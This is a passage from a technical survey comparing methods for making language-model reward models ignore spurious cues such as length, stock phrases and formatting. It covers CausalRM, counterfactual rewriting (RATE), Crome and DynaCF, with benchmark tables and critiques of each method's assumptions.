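- The squared distance makes the two lists together sufficient to reconstruct h, through a decoder d.
- L_pref(S) is the loss of an adversary, a small extra predictor that tries to infer the preference from S. The adversary learns to reduce this loss, while the rest of the network learns to increase it.

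This objective may not keep a spurious feature out of C. If longer responses tend to win in the training data, length helps predict preference, so the preference loss favors encoding it in C as the adversarial term pushes it out of S. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered, up to a relabelling, but their proof assumes that the data come from several environments across which only the spurious part varies, and that the learned C has the same distribution in all of them. No term in the objective enforces the second assumption.

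The results are better than this argument would suggest. On mathematical problems, the spread of average rewards across response lengths was 0.03 with CausalRM and 0.13 without the adversary. Yang and colleagues also compared CausalRM directly with the MMD penalty and with ODIN, which gives length a separate part of the reward and discards it before reinforcement learning. Both the MMD penalty and ODIN were given Z. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the preferred response higher. In the dialogue data, a stock opening was added to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in training, and to 30% of both in testing.

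| Reward model | Maths, similar data | Maths, new data | Dialogue, similar data | Dialogue, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The MMD penalty recovered most of the accuracy that the standard model had lost because of the stock opening, and CausalRM recovered more. On length, the spread of rewards was 0.09 with the penalty and 0.12 with ODIN. The researchers do not say whether the MMD penalty in this comparison was marginal or conditional, which matters for the dialogue data, where they had again assigned Z according to the label.

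Better reward models also led to better chatbots. After reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, chatbots trained with CausalRM gave correct final answers on similar data 74.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the best competing method and 67.8% for a standard reward model.

The flat relation between reward and length is evidence about independence, because it compares different responses. Another of the paper's tests edited individual responses, replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one and leaving the working unchanged. The reward fell in 86% of cases with CausalRM and in 65% with the standard model. This test checks that f responds to something it should use. The equivalent test for length would need a long and a short version of the same response.

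### Pairs instead of penalties

With such versions, training can target the definition directly. The loss gets an extra term such as

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\big(f(X(z))-f(X(z'))\big)^2\big],$$

which is zero only if the rewards match in every pair. The predictor that reverses its verdict whenever the tone changes passes every test of independence, but it would fail on the first pair.

The idea is older than reward models. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, researchers used *counterfactual data augmentation* against gender bias in 2018 and 2019, for example by swapping "he" and "she". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton extended it to text classification in 2020 by having people rewrite the texts. Human edits are expensive, and Joshi and He found in 2022 that edited data can fail to improve generalisation because the edits are not diverse enough. For instance, if editors always reverse the sentiment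 of a review by changing its adjectives, a classifier can learn to rely only on adjectives.

Language models have made text easy to edit, but what a reward model learns from an edited text still depends on its label. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training comparisons in which neither response had a certain feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original preference. In every added comparison, therefore, only the rejected response has the feature. This trains the reward model to penalize the feature, whereas a tie would have trained it to ignore the feature.

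On average, disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had given these last two features no more weight than people did, so the added comparisons overcorrected. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

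### Errors in generated counterfactuals

A language model that rewrites a text to change Z usually changes other things as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else. To show the effect, they took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and then tested whether the first letter affected a reward model's score. One of these reviews began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. The rewritten version began with "Great" and scored −5.6. This comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the rewrite also removed the typos.

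To correct this, they rewrite the text a second time, back to the original value of Z, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite began "It was great" and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter is zero. As the researchers increased the share of misspelt words, the estimate from single rewrites became less accurate, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

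Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect of Z if the unwanted changes have the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and if their effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else. Typos fit the first assumption well, but length fits it less well, because a rewriter has to leave something out to shorten a text and find something to say to lengthen it.

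For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewrites than in a plain comparison of long and short responses. Part of the apparent length bias may therefore be a reward for other qualities that long responses tend to have. The MMD penalty is built on the plain comparison, so it penalizes the whole difference between long and short responses, including the part that double rewriting attributes to other qualities.

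The correction works better for measurement than for training. An error that occurs in every rewrite, such as fixing typos, cancels within each pair of rewrites, but errors that vary between rewrites cancel only on average. If a shortened response has lost a necessary step and training requires equal rewards for both versions, that pair trains f to give the step no value. An average effect of zero is also weaker than invariance, which requires no effect on any individual response.

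### Crome: better answers, worse answers and ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Crome, which uses language models to edit the qualities of an answer that f should respond to. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. A language model is then prompted to improve a weak answer, or worsen a good one, in one of these qualities. The original and edited answers form a comparison in which the better one is labeled as preferred.

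Further pairs teach f what to ignore. Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so the pair counts as a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. For small differences it is close to 0.69 + Δ²/8, so it behaves like the squared penalty on pairs. Crome keeps only the generated pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

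The two answers in each tie differ in many ways at once, so they are not a pair of the form X(z) and X(z′). This is convenient because nobody has to specify which differences are spurious, but it weakens the guarantee. A reward model could satisfy every tie by giving extra reward for length only in answers that address the question, which are the ones that matter in use.

The researchers generated the pairs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and trained several reward models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for one of these models, which is based on Gemma-2-9B and compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons with answers taken from other questions.

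| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across six combinations of base model and type of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's. The gains were in safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome scored slightly below RRM in five of the six combinations.

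RewardBench mostly measures whether f recognises good answers, while reWordBench tests invariance more directly by applying 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so it already had most of its lead on the unaltered texts.

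Crome also helped to select answers. For each of 2,985 prompts, each reward model picked the best of several generated answers. With 32 answers to choose from, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%. With four answers, the figures were 28.1% and 13.9%. A larger set is more likely to contain an unusual answer that exploits a flaw in f, so it is encouraging that Crome's lead was no smaller with 32 answers than with four.

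The most informative experiment for counterfactual invariance compares different kinds of tie. One kind pairs an answer with its paraphrase. Another pairs the better answer with a rewrite of the worse one that matches the better answer's content but keeps the worse answer's style. Both are closer to X(z) and X(z′) than the ties made with unrelated questions. Every kind of tie improved on Crome without ties. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while matching the content gave the best results on reWordBench, 12.5% above RRM.

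The pairs that most resembled counterfactuals of style produced the reward model most robust to changes of style. Srivastava and colleagues still prefer the unrelated questions, because a rewrite intended to change only style can also change content, which would make a tie label wrong. They also prove, for an idealised model, that the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that improving the content never changes a spurious feature, although the paper gives the example of an answer whose length changes when it becomes clearer.

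### DynaCF: counterfactuals as a measuring instrument

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual pairs without asking for equal rewards. Their method rewrites the preferred response in up to six ways and measures how far its lead over the rejected response moves. If m is the original lead and m′ the lead after a rewrite, then

$$|m-m'|=\big|\big(f(X_w)-f(X_l)\big)-\big(f(X_w')-f(X_l)\big)\big|=|f(X_w)-f(X_w')|.$$

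The rejected response cancels, so the shift is exactly the difference that counterfactual invariance requires to be zero. The sensitivity score s is the average shift plus a surcharge for rewrites that make the rejected response win. The comparison then gets the weight

$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

in the ordinary preference loss. If a response leads by 0.8 and still leads by 0.6 without its headings and bullets, its weight is 0.8. If it would trail by 0.3 without them, its weight is 0.1. The reward model thus learns less from comparisons that it currently decides on presentation.

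DynaCF uses fixed rules to produce its rewrites, which limits the kinds of error Reber and colleagues found. The rules remove formatting, repeated sentences, filler and overconfident phrases, and they shorten a response only if it is much longer than the response it is compared with. A rewrite must share at least 55% of its words or symbols with the original. The threshold is 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, and all numbers must be kept. These checks can't guarantee that a rewrite preserves the meaning, because deleting a single "not" would leave the overlap almost unchanged. But a bad rewrite does less harm in DynaCF than in training for equality, since it can only reduce the weight of a human comparison.

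Liu and colleagues trained reward models based on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. RM-Bench is a test whose hard comparisons make superficial cues unreliable.

| Model and training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
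| 8B, standard | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

The gains are concentrated in the hard comparisons, as one would expect if the method reduces reliance on presentation. But the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance. The larger model improved by at most 0.6 points on the other two benchmarks.

The sensitivity scores have to be recomputed from the model as it trains. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, worse than with no reweighting. An untrained reward model has not learned the shortcuts, so its scores reduce the weight of the wrong comparisons. Recomputing the scores throughout training adds about 12–13% overhead.

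The researchers also tried adding the rewritten responses as training examples, and average accuracy over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the weight of the added loss. They take this as support for using counterfactuals only as probes. However, the added loss trained the reward model to score the rewritten response above the rejected one, not to give it the same reward as the original. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of training for equal rewards.

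### What each route assumes

The published scores don't show whether the penalty or the pairs work better. Wang and colleagues mostly evaluated chatbots after reinforcement learning, while Srivastava and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly evaluated reward models. The studies also used different base models and training data. Yang and colleagues directly compared the MMD penalty with CausalRM, which uses no pairs.

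The two methods differ more clearly in what an analyst needs to know. A penalty requires a value of Z for each response and the right causal graph. With generated pairs, the analyst doesn't have to choose between marginal and conditional independence, or make sure that each batch has enough responses in every bin. Pairs are also cheap to generate. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

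But pairs also rely on causal assumptions, which are in the instruction to the rewriter. "Make this answer longer and change nothing else" produces padding, while "Make this answer longer by adding relevant detail" produces a better answer, so equal rewards make sense only for the first. With a penalty, the analyst states in a graph which effects of Z the predictor may use. With pairs, the analyst makes the same decision when wording the prompt, where it is easier to get right for a feature like padding but also easier to overlook.

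Wang and colleagues considered it infeasible to create realistic pairs for length, because it is hard to say what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words. Other features allow exact pairs without a language model. In the flattery experiments, a program could delete the stock phrase from each response and compare the two rewards. The researchers had inserted the phrase themselves, so the shortened text is the true counterfactual, as the text with swapped suffixes was in 2021. The comparison would measure how close an MMD penalty or CausalRM brings rewards to invariance in individual cases, which can't be determined from the chatbots' behaviour or the accuracy of the rankings.
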